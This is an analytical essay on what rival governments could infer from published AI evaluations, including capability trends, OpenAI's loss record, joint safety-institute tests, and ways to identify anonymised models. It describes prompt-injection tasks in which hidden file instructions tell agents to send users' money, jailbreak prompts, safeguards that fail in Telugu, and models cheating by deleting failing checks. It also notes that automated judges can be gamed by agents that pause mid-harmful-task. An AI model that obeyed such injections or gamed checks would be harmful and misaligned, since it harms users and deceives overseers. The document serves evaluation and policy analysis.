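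The pace of progress is much more certain than any single time horizon. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact and ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about those times. Some of these assumptions changed the horizons substantially. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate.

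If METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and both the level and the trend would be wrong. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

A foreign planner can turn the trend into a forecast. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the best public model in November 2027 would have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An error of up to 10% in the doubling time would put the horizon between 220 and 350 hours. The larger risk to the forecast is that the doubling time will change, as it has before.

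### What a trend can't explain

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizons, and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

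They couldn't determine an exact rate, because several other curves predicted nearly as well. They also couldn't isolate a cause, because developers began giving models more time to think, using more reinforcement learning and training models to reason step by step within the same few months. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best, so a rival that read only those would overestimate progress in everything else.

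A national trend line can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split Epoch's index by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up later because it started large-scale reinforcement learning later, while many people credit AI agents that help with AI research. The scores fit both explanations. The difference matters to a rival because an ordinary catch-up happens once, but research by AI agents might keep speeding up.

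### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which reveals more about a laboratory's internal work than any benchmark score. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on how far they go before safety work catches up. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki wrote that the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it.

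For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All the models were measured on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With steady growth in computing power, scaling laws would predict that the decline gradually slows.

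*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. So nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from longer reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's loss record as confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still has room to improve.

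The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that people who follow the industry already knew OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks the simplest explanation for the faster fall is that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied those two years of research and had plenty of unused computing power ready, which would make the fall a burst of catching up. But if AI is now speeding up the research itself, the fall could continue or even accelerate, and a rival would draw a very different conclusion about next year.

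Nobody can tell from the loss record which is right, or how many chips OpenAI used. Suppose the loss was 1 at the start of a year and fell by 0.156. Effective compute would have grown about 30-fold if b = 0.05 in the scaling law, but about 5-fold if b = 0.1. Some unknown part of the loss will also never go away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Even an exact figure for effective compute would have to be split between chips and methods. Training on more code of the kind OpenAI writes would also lower the loss on this test.

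The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and a newer model looks worse than it is. Mowshowitz isn't sure that OpenAI corrected for this. The change could have made the curve look too flat after 2024, but it wouldn't explain a bend in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

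General ability tests do not show the bend seen in the loss record. A rival that read only the loss record would therefore expect a larger jump in ability than the tests have found so far. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

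A Chinese laboratory can't put its own models on OpenAI's curve, because it doesn't have the test code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki acknowledged the measure is hard to compare between companies. A rival can use the curve's slope and the date of its bend, but not its level. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so rivals now have loss curves from two of the leading American companies.

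### Unnamed models and the dates of tests

An institute can let rivals learn the pace of progress without revealing which company is responsible for it. The first edition of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, summarised two years of tests on more than 30 unnamed models. The average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%, and the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

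Leaving out model names hides less when a chart shows each model separately with a date. METR published such a chart in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but the chart stayed in, with labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4". In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them. dprkay concluded that they were versions of the same pretrained models, about three weeks of progress apart, and guessed from Model 4's timing and high score that it belonged to the Mythos family. dprkay made these guesses with a coding agent and the public chart, and nobody has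 confirmed them.

The date of a test matters most for a model that is not yet on sale, because it shows rivals that the model existed by that day, usually before they would otherwise know. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If an institute reported a test dated 1 November, a rival could infer that the company had probably started training by the beginning of August.

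A rival can work out how far an unreleased model is ahead of public ones from its score and date. OpenAI's loss record includes an unreleased internal model, and Raschka notes that the chart plots models by the date of release or evaluation. Cotra and Denain left that model out of their fit, but a rival could include it. If an internal model had a loss 0.04 below that of the newest public one, it would be about three months ahead at the recent rate of improvement of 0.156 a year. The same conversion works for time horizons, where an unreleased model with twice the best public horizon would be 3.6 months ahead.

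Series that use only release dates can mislead in the other direction. Suppose American companies cut the time they hold models back before release from six months to three over a year. The models released that year would contain 15 months of research, so progress would look 25% faster than it was. A rival that had the test dates could see the shorter delay and correct for it.

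## The joint tests of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The International Network published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. Its members wanted to know why careful testers get different results, so they picked models that outsiders could already use. A rival therefore learned very little about anyone's AI from the scores, but could learn more about how governments test. The July 2025 report is also a useful trial of anonymity, because it replaced the models' names with letters but included enough technical detail for a reader to narrow down which models some letters stood for.

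### Llama and three testers, November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B through three public benchmarks in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that they expected two of the benchmarks to be too easy to distinguish between strong models, but accepted this because they were studying the process of testing together.

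The nine-point spread on the reading test, described earlier, came from deliberate differences in prompting. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the three teams planned tests that were much more alike, with eight worked examples followed by step-by-step reasoning. They still got 89.9% (Singapore), 94.8% (Britain) and 96.4% (the United States). After swapping code and transcripts, they found that their programs allowed answers of different lengths and extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

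If all the problems were equally hard, the rise from 89.9% to 96.2% would equal about 180 points on CAISI's scale, or more than three months of progress at the recent rate of leading American models. A foreign analyst who saw only Singapore's first figure would have badly underrated the model.

Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written the worked examples in English for every language, and members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

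### Mistral and Gemma in ten languages, February 2025

Native speakers did much of the work in the next exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The United States is the only network member not listed.

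*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, 148 about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A third model judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts and overruled those they disagreed with.

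Answers in languages other than English were usually slightly less safe, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. One model gave acceptable answers more than 80% of the time and the other more than 60%. Protection against trick prompts was weakest. In several languages, including Mandarin, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

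### Agents under six letters, July 2025

An agent is a model that plans, uses software tools and acts over many steps. The Network published its tests of agents in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The tests were meant mainly to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

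The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists the same nine participants as the language test. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* refers to a joint test with nine other members, which would make ten participants, including the United States. CAISI wrote the version of one cyber benchmark that the testers used. It also hosted the Network's meeting in December 2025 (CAISI, 2026), so its absence from the list doesn't mean it had left the group.

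Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent got 156 tasks in each of nine languages (English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu), or about 1,400 in all. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the total as roughly 1,500 tasks, along with some 1,200 tools. The tools were simulated, so agents moved no real money.

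In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others the user asked the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to get wrong, for example because two contacts had the same name. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction, or, in the harmless tasks, either finished safely or asked for clarification.

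Model A, a larger closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between 14% and 35%. With 156 tasks and a single run per language, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 4 points, so most of the differences between languages with adjacent scores could be due to chance.

A low pass rate doesn't always indicate a dangerous agent, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it couldn't use the tools. A high pass rate can be misleading too. The Canadian team found that both agents did better in Farsi than in English when the user was innocent, even when someone had planted a hidden instruction. The team suspected that the agents were less able to carry out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

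Two more models, C and D, judged the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with the human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too lenient. Some agents started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure, but the judge models sometimes passed it.

Britain led the cyber tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Two openly released models, E and F, attempted capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system or decodes a file to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from Cybench, which has 40 at a professional level, and Intercode, which has 79 that proved much easier. Each model got ten attempts at every puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The success rates in the table come from runs with temperature, a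 setting that controls randomness, at 1.0.

| Result | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on Intercode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Success rate on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that ran out of tokens | 81% | 19% |
| Failed attempts in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Attempts with the same tool call at least three times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Attempts in which the agent's reasoning stalled | 55.3% | 3.6% |
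| Attempts in which the agent called a tool that didn't exist | 2% | 33% |

The two models had similar success rates on Cybench but failed in different ways. Model E kept repeating the same plan until it ran out of tokens, and doubling its budget to 5 million hardly helped. Model F tended to stop early.

### Later tests and the 2026 guide

The Network does not appear to have run a fourth joint test. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a list of international activities up to May 2026, has no entry on joint testing after July 2025. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up on their own, testing how agents leak data when nobody is attacking them, using 12 routine tasks such as taking on a new employee. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, as described earlier.

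In July 2026 the Network's members met in Seoul and released their first guide to good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network published the guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under its new initials, NAAIMES. The testing procedure described earlier comes from this guide, which is meant for independent testers. It covers tests that software can grade and leaves out most of the problems specific to testing agents.

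Much of its advice deals with errors the joint tests exposed. Testers should start with small trial runs, read the transcripts of failed attempts, and check that a model's scores roughly match those its developer reported. A large mismatch may mean the company hosting the model has set it up badly. Testers should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online or deleting a check it is failing.

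The guide's most specific rule is to divide a benchmark's questions into three groups. Testers use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80% to improve prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the same questions they use for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can reserve a bigger share for the final score.

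The rule makes a published score less biased but also less precise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, it leaves 20 to 30 for the final score. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 5 points to between 9 and 11, so a rival would also learn less from the score.

### What a rival could learn

As with Llama, Beijing could have measured the ability of most of the later models itself, since Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and four of the six lettered models had published weights. Models A and C were closed, but both were presumably on sale, since their developers had described them as multilingual without naming particular languages. The published results therefore gave Beijing almost no new information about the open models and probably little about the closed ones.

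The pass rates for fraud and data leaks are also a poor measure of ability for a rival, since they depend on both a model's caution and its skill with tools. They show where safeguards are weak. For example, both agents refused an English request to pose as a Kenyan phone company and ask a customer for a PIN, but carried out the same request in Telugu. Criminals could exploit this weakness, although any Telugu speaker could have discovered it by trying.

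None of the reports gives the computing power used to train a model. The closest they come is a set of extra tests by South Korea, which compared smaller and larger versions of two open models. The larger versions usually passed more often, but one did worse on fraud than the smaller version of the same model. The reports do give the testers' token limits. Ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, come to at most about 3 billion tokens per model.

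The tests also provide no useful evidence of the pace of progress, because each used different models and tasks. In the language test, some categories reached pass rates of about 99%, while the best results for agents were around 60 to 70%. This gap does not show that models became less safe in the five months between the two tests. UK AISI warns that the tests differed in their models, topics and amounts of data, and suggests only that agents may be harder to make safe.

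A foreign testing team could learn much more about method. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a team could halve its costs by stopping at five. The models gained almost nothing from budgets above one million tokens. Removing the Python tool barely hindered them, because they ran Python through the command line instead, but this used about 13 times as many tokens for Model E on Intercode and 120 times as many for Model F.

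The failure analysis would save a team from repeating mistakes. Some puzzles required a download that the test computers couldn't make. Another puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which spoiled four of ten attempts. Signs of faults like these appeared in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's, so the published scores probably understate both models' abilities somewhat.

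A ministry that wanted to use an open-weight model for hacking could apply the same lessons, such as trying several temperature settings on a few puzzles before choosing one. The gain would be modest, since even the better model solved only about a tenth of Cybench. If I were a regulator, I'd worry more about the reports revealing the tests' weaknesses. Automated judges tend to pass an agent that pauses halfway through a harmful task, so a developer that knew this could train its agents to pause.

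### Crossing names off the list

A reader who wants to identify an unnamed model can start with a list of candidates and cross off those that don't fit. If there are 32 candidates, it takes five correct yes/no answers that each halve the list, or 5 bits of information, to find the right one. Descriptions, scores and technical settings can each supply some of that information.

In the language test, Vij and colleagues named both models and hid only which one got which scores. They also published the prompts. A reader could download both models, run the 699 English prompts and see which one came closer to Model A's result. The standard error of each score would be under 2 points, so one run would be enough if the gap between the two models' scores was anywhere near 20 points.

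Descriptions can mislead, however. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2 27B, but the published weights of Mistral Large have 123 billion. If the report had not named the models, a reader who trusted the description would have wrongly ruled out Mistral Large.

The agent test does not name the models, but its descriptions are quite detailed. Several commercial models could be Model A, which is described as "larger, closed-weights". Model B is easier to identify. Its developer officially supports three of the nine languages tested, namely English, French and Hindi. Meta lists eight languages for its Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), and the same three are the only ones that were in the test. Llama 4 also fits, as might models that other companies have built on Llama, so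 the match points to a family of models rather than a single one.

The best clues for Models E and F are technical settings. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one of the tokens. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. The top_k setting limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, a top_p of 0.95 keeps the first two, and a top_p of 1 keeps every token.

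Seah and colleagues report that Model F ran with a top_p of 0.95 and a top_k of 64, and Model E with a top_p of 1 and no top_k. Developers often publish recommended values for these settings with their models' weights. Google's configuration file for Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has the same values as Model F. Meta's file for Llama 3.1 has a top_p of 0.9, and Alibaba recommends a top_k of 20 for its Qwen3 models. Model E's values switch both limits off, which is a common default in software for running models, so they are consistent with almost any model.

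The match for Model F is strong evidence but not proof, because testers can choose any values. Suppose Model F is equally likely to be any of 32 open models, including the four sizes of Gemma 3. Suppose also that testers use a developer's recommended values 80% of the time and would pick Gemma's values for another model 2% of the time. The match then raises the chance that Model F is a Gemma 3 model from 12.5% to 85%. If testers would pick Gemma's values for another model 10% of the time, the chance rises only to 53%. The 2% rate seems more realistic, since the testers evidently did not use one standard setting for both models.

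Scores could narrow the list further. Public leaderboards wouldn't help much, because a Cybench score from one attempt per puzzle can have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Model F's 8.2% would be consistent with any leaderboard score up to about 17%, even without differences in software. A reader could narrow the list much more by running the four sizes of Gemma 3 on Intercode with the same set-up and ten attempts per puzzle. The standard error of the difference from Model F's published score would then be at most 2.5 points, enough to separate models whose scores are more than about 5 points apart.

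Scores in the report can be used to match models between chapters. The Japanese chapter includes a warning that its model letters may not correspond to those in the main text. But on English tasks with hidden instructions, Model A passed 31% of the fraud tasks and 84% of the data-leak tasks in both the Japanese and Australian chapters. On openly harmful English tasks, Model B scored 44% and 10% in both. The letters in the two chapters therefore almost certainly refer to the same models. This match was easy because both teams were marking the same transcripts.

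A model's writing style can also help identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions, but its method requires access to the unnamed model, which readers of a report don't have. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that needed only text and picked the right source out of five well-known models 97% of the time. Seah and colleagues quote many lines from Model F's transcripts, including its statement that it was "completely and utterly giving up". Such short fragments are much weaker evidence than the full answers given to the classifier, but they could help to choose between a few remaining candidates.

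Mistakes in a report can also hide a model's identity. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E did worse as the temperature rose and Model F was hardly affected. Their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary reverse the two models. The detailed analysis is more believable, because Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, and Model F's limits on unlikely tokens would explain why it was steadier. Someone probably swapped the letters when writing the findings. A reader who relied on the summary and tested candidates for Model F by raising the temperature could rule out the right one because its scores held steady.

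Good documentation makes anonymity harder to maintain. NAAIMES advises testers to record the temperature, top_p, top_k and other settings of a test. An institute that publishes all of these for a model named only by a letter gives readers most of what they need to identify it. NAAIMES also advises testers to compare their results with the developer's own scores, and a reader can make the same comparison to identify the model by searching developers' announcements for matching scores.

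### An unreleased model in a small field

Identifying Model B or Model F would do no harm, since anyone can download the likely candidates. The same clues would matter much more if they identified an unreleased model.

Suppose an institute publishes a score for "Model G", and a rival knows that one of four American companies built it. As in the earlier example, the rival's estimate of each company's unreleased model has a standard deviation of 200 points, and the score has a standard error of 50. The score gives the rival 2.0 bits of information about a company's model if it knows that company built Model G, but a little over 0.1 bits about any one company's model if all four are equally likely to have built it.

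Two clues that each halved the list of four companies would remove that protection by leaving only one. Some companies let customers set top_k and others don't, so reporting a value for it could rule some of them out. The date of the test could rule out a company that had just released its newest model and was unlikely to have another one ready. The rival could also wait until the companies had released their models, then run the same tests and look for the closest match, though by then the score would be much less useful.

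Even perfect anonymity would mainly protect the company from its competitors. A foreign ministry may not care which American company built Model G. If all four candidates are American, the score shows that at least one American laboratory has a model of roughly that ability, even if no one works out which laboratory it is. Anonymous labels would hide more from a rival state if the candidates came from several countries, as they could in a joint test that included an unreleased French model.

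## The argument that aggregate scores are safe to share

An institute that publishes averages but holds back the detailed results relies, usually without saying so, on an argument with four premises:

1. A score reports an outcome, not a method.
2. Most of what a score reveals is already public.
3. Coarse reporting hides the rest.
4. The gains in trust and common understanding outweigh whatever still leaks.

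If all four are true, governments can publish aggregate scores for their country's best models without helping a rival much. The argument works well for most scores governments have published, but it is much weaker for the few scores a rival would most want.

### Outcomes and methods

An aggregate score doesn't reveal how a model was trained. An engineer in Shenzhen who reads that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking challenges is no closer to building a model that can do the same. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of hazardous material that tests for dangerous abilities can spread. Publishing only a score spreads one of them, the results. The other three are the test questions, the techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability, and any models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous.

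They advise caution even about sharing results. A public score could show that a new kind of offensive technology works, and so encourage governments to invest in weapons programmes, hacking or tools for repressing their citizens. They compare this to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was supposedly that it was possible. Thurnherr similarly warns that leaked results can steer a competitor's research.

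Suppose a ministry is considering a $100 million programme to build a hacking model that would be worth $500 million if it worked. If the ministry estimates a 10% chance of success, the expected value is $50 million and it rejects the programme. If a foreign test score then raises that estimate to 40%, the expected value becomes $200 million and the ministry goes ahead, although its engineers have learned nothing about how to build the model.

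A published score would prompt a rival to start a programme only if the rival learned something new from it. Before 1945 many physicists doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb soon, and the bombing of Hiroshima proved that it was possible. Chinese developers already know that AI can attack software, because GLM-5.3 has done it. An American score a few points higher than they expected probably wouldn't lead them to start a programme if GLM-5.3's results hadn't.

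An average doesn't show which line of research produced it, so Thurnherr's worry applies more to a rival's choice of goals than to its choice of techniques. Narrow tests give better hints about goals than broad ones. A high score on attacks against the Chrome browser, for example, shows that someone has made progress on a particular military problem. But network defenders can read the same score and may fix their software sooner because of it. Despite their caution, Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers consider ways of reporting results to outsiders.

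The argument is weaker when an institute explains how it got the score. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an instruction that testers found useful and that some developers now build into their reasoning models. Other scientists need such details to check an institute's work, so the reports most useful to them also reveal the most about method.

Shevlane and colleagues also warn that if developers share results before a model's release, competitors may rush out their own models and spend less time on safety. Dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so a competitor could learn even from a safety test score that it is falling behind. This warning has more force for models that companies keep in-house for months than for models about to go on sale, since the release itself will reveal the same thing within weeks.

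Secrecy can also make governments rush. A government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst, and a published score showing a smaller lead than it feared would relieve some of the pressure to rush. Whether publication speeds up a race or slows it down probably depends on what the government reading the score believed beforehand.

### What is already public

A government score for a released model usually adds half a bit of information or less. But that doesn't justify publishing a score for an unreleased model, from a test with safeguards switched off, or in a secret domain such as attacks on military networks.

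Thurnherr's framework deals with part of this problem through timing. For any information that would be useful to share, she asks whether it includes a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. An institute should share the information if both answers are clearly no, and should not if either is yes. Anything in between needs a case-by-case decision.

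| Thurnherr's category | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Share with the whole network | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| "Gray area" | Decide case by case | Test results shared after a model's release, detailed test methods, capability forecasts |
| "High trust" | Withhold, or share only with particular allies | Test results shared before a model's release, access to the model, companies' reports of cyber incidents |

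Thurnherr gives two reasons for withholding test results until a company releases the model. A leak could help a foreign rival catch up, and it could help the company's commercial competitors, which would make the company less willing to work with the institute. After the release, sharing detailed results builds trust between institutes and gives them a more accurate common picture of the best models. But an institute that shares them without the company's agreement could still damage their relationship, which the institute needs because most institutes can't compel companies to give them access.

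A rule that institutes publish nothing about a model until its release would protect most scores, and a delay of a few weeks rarely matters to customers or researchers. But a company may never release its strongest model, and even after release a rival can't reproduce a test run with the safeguards off. Thurnherr acknowledges that results on some topics may be far more sensitive than results on others, and suggests that later work divide her categories more finely.

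Relying on what is already public also causes a problem when several institutes do it. In the earlier example of an unreleased model, the first published score revealed 2.0 bits to a rival and the second added only 0.5. If two institutes each expect the other to publish, both can conclude that their own score will add little, and together reveal 2.5 bits, more than either would have been willing to reveal alone. Members of the International Network could avoid this by agreeing to judge the combined effect of their releases.

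### Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold

Shevlane and colleagues suggest a way for developers to warn one another while revealing little. A developer would promptly report any unexpected or important alignment problem, meaning a case where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and describe only in general terms how it trained the model. It would also report when a model passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The thresholds could be high, so that the reports contained little detail, and developers would wait until release to share more.

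Governments could adopt the same policy for published scores. A yes/no statement gives a rival at most one bit of information on average, though a surprising answer can give much more.

Reporting only whether a model has crossed the threshold gives no warning as it approaches. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 points on CAISI's scale and the best models gain 54 points a month, as they did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A country whose best model is at 950 points would cross in about four weeks, and one at 550 points in more than eight months, but both would report "not crossed". Shevlane and colleagues want tests to cover a wide range of difficulty and, ideally, to produce a number, so that researchers can follow progress towards a danger threshold. Their policy for sharing results gives up part of that benefit.

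Threshold reports also contain errors that readers can't see. If a test has a standard error of 50 points, it will wrongly report that a model has crossed the threshold about one time in six when the model's true ability is 50 points below it. Readers could tell that the result was close from the full score and its margin of error, but not from a yes/no statement. Customers would lose even more information, because they couldn't compare two models on the same side of the threshold.

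An institute can give more warning by adding thresholds. If they are 200 points apart, the best models will cross a new one roughly every four months. But each crossing can then reveal almost as much as the exact score. Suppose a developer completes a model every two months, each 108 points stronger than the last, and an institute tests them all in the same way. A rival that knows this schedule can work out that the first model to cross a threshold scored between 0 and 108 points above it. Allowing for the test's own error, the rival can estimate the model's ability to within about 59 points, compared with 50 points from the exact score.

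Rivals have agreed before to limit how much detail they can observe. Under the Open Skies Treaty, as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a resolution the parties had fixed in advance. The observed country could also inspect the aircraft before the flight, so each side knew how much detail the other would see. Governments could similarly agree on which AI tests to run and how coarsely to report the scores, but they would have to renegotiate the tests often because benchmarks become too easy as models improve.

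Rival states would also need a reason to believe each other. An inspector can check a camera, but a foreign government can't check a report that a threshold was "not crossed" without the model or the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that the developer wants to protect the model and the tester wants to protect the questions. A rival with neither would have to trust the tester, and is least likely to do so when the result is reassuring.

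### Sharing with allies and sharing with rivals

Thurnherr expects three benefits when institutes share information. Institutes that agree on standards spare companies conflicting demands and make it harder for a developer to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness about risks builds trust in countries that have leading AI companies. Institutes also get more done when they don't duplicate each other's work.

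But these are benefits of sharing within an allied network, where a rival sees the information only if it leaks. Suppose that sharing a result is worth 5 units to the institute, that the harm if a rival saw it would be 10, and that each of the nine other members of the network has an independent 5% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 37%, so the expected harm is 3.7 units and sharing with the network is worthwhile. Publishing the same result would cause the full 10 units of harm, so it would be justified only if the public benefits were worth at least another 5 units. An institute's decision to share a "gray area" result with allies is therefore weak evidence that it should publish the result.

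The benefits also change when the other party is a rival. American developers are unlikely to move to China for its safety rules, so shared standards would do little to keep them from leaving. Building trust might matter more, because the two governments have so little of it now and a misunderstanding could be more dangerous. Better testing in China would also help the United States directly, since people everywhere use Chinese open-weight models and are affected by their flaws.

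However, much of this benefit doesn't depend on scores. Thurnherr links the savings in effort mainly to shared research plans, testing methods and software, and she lists evaluation standards and software among the things that institutes should share by default. A government could share these with a rival and keep its scores secret. Scores add evidence of how capable the best models are, and the same evidence makes them useful as intelligence. The premise about trust is therefore strongest for plans, methods, standards and software, which hardly anyone proposes to hide.

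Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The nearest equivalent in AI is a method for finding or preventing a dangerous fault, whereas a capability score for an unreleased model is more like a figure for the power of a new warhead.

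### Why the subject of a test matters more than the score

Bucknall and colleagues rate how risky it would be for rivals to work together on four areas of technical AI safety. These include verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used. They also include protocols, which are written standards and good practice, and infrastructure, which includes shared software and computers.

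| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
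| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals better, though they don't think governments should avoid the other two areas. Evaluations get their highest rating for sensitive information because of what some of them test. Building a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break into a power grid takes specialist knowledge that a government would not want to share. Testing whether a model makes false or biased statements doesn't require such knowledge, and tests in many languages may even need foreign experts.

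The rating would not change much if the testers reported results more coarsely. Publishing a model's average accuracy in Swahili to three decimal places would be harmless, while a single "yes" on whether a model can design a new pathogen could alarm any defence ministry that read it. An institute deciding what to publish should therefore probably sort its tests by subject before deciding whether to report results as decimals, bands or thresholds.

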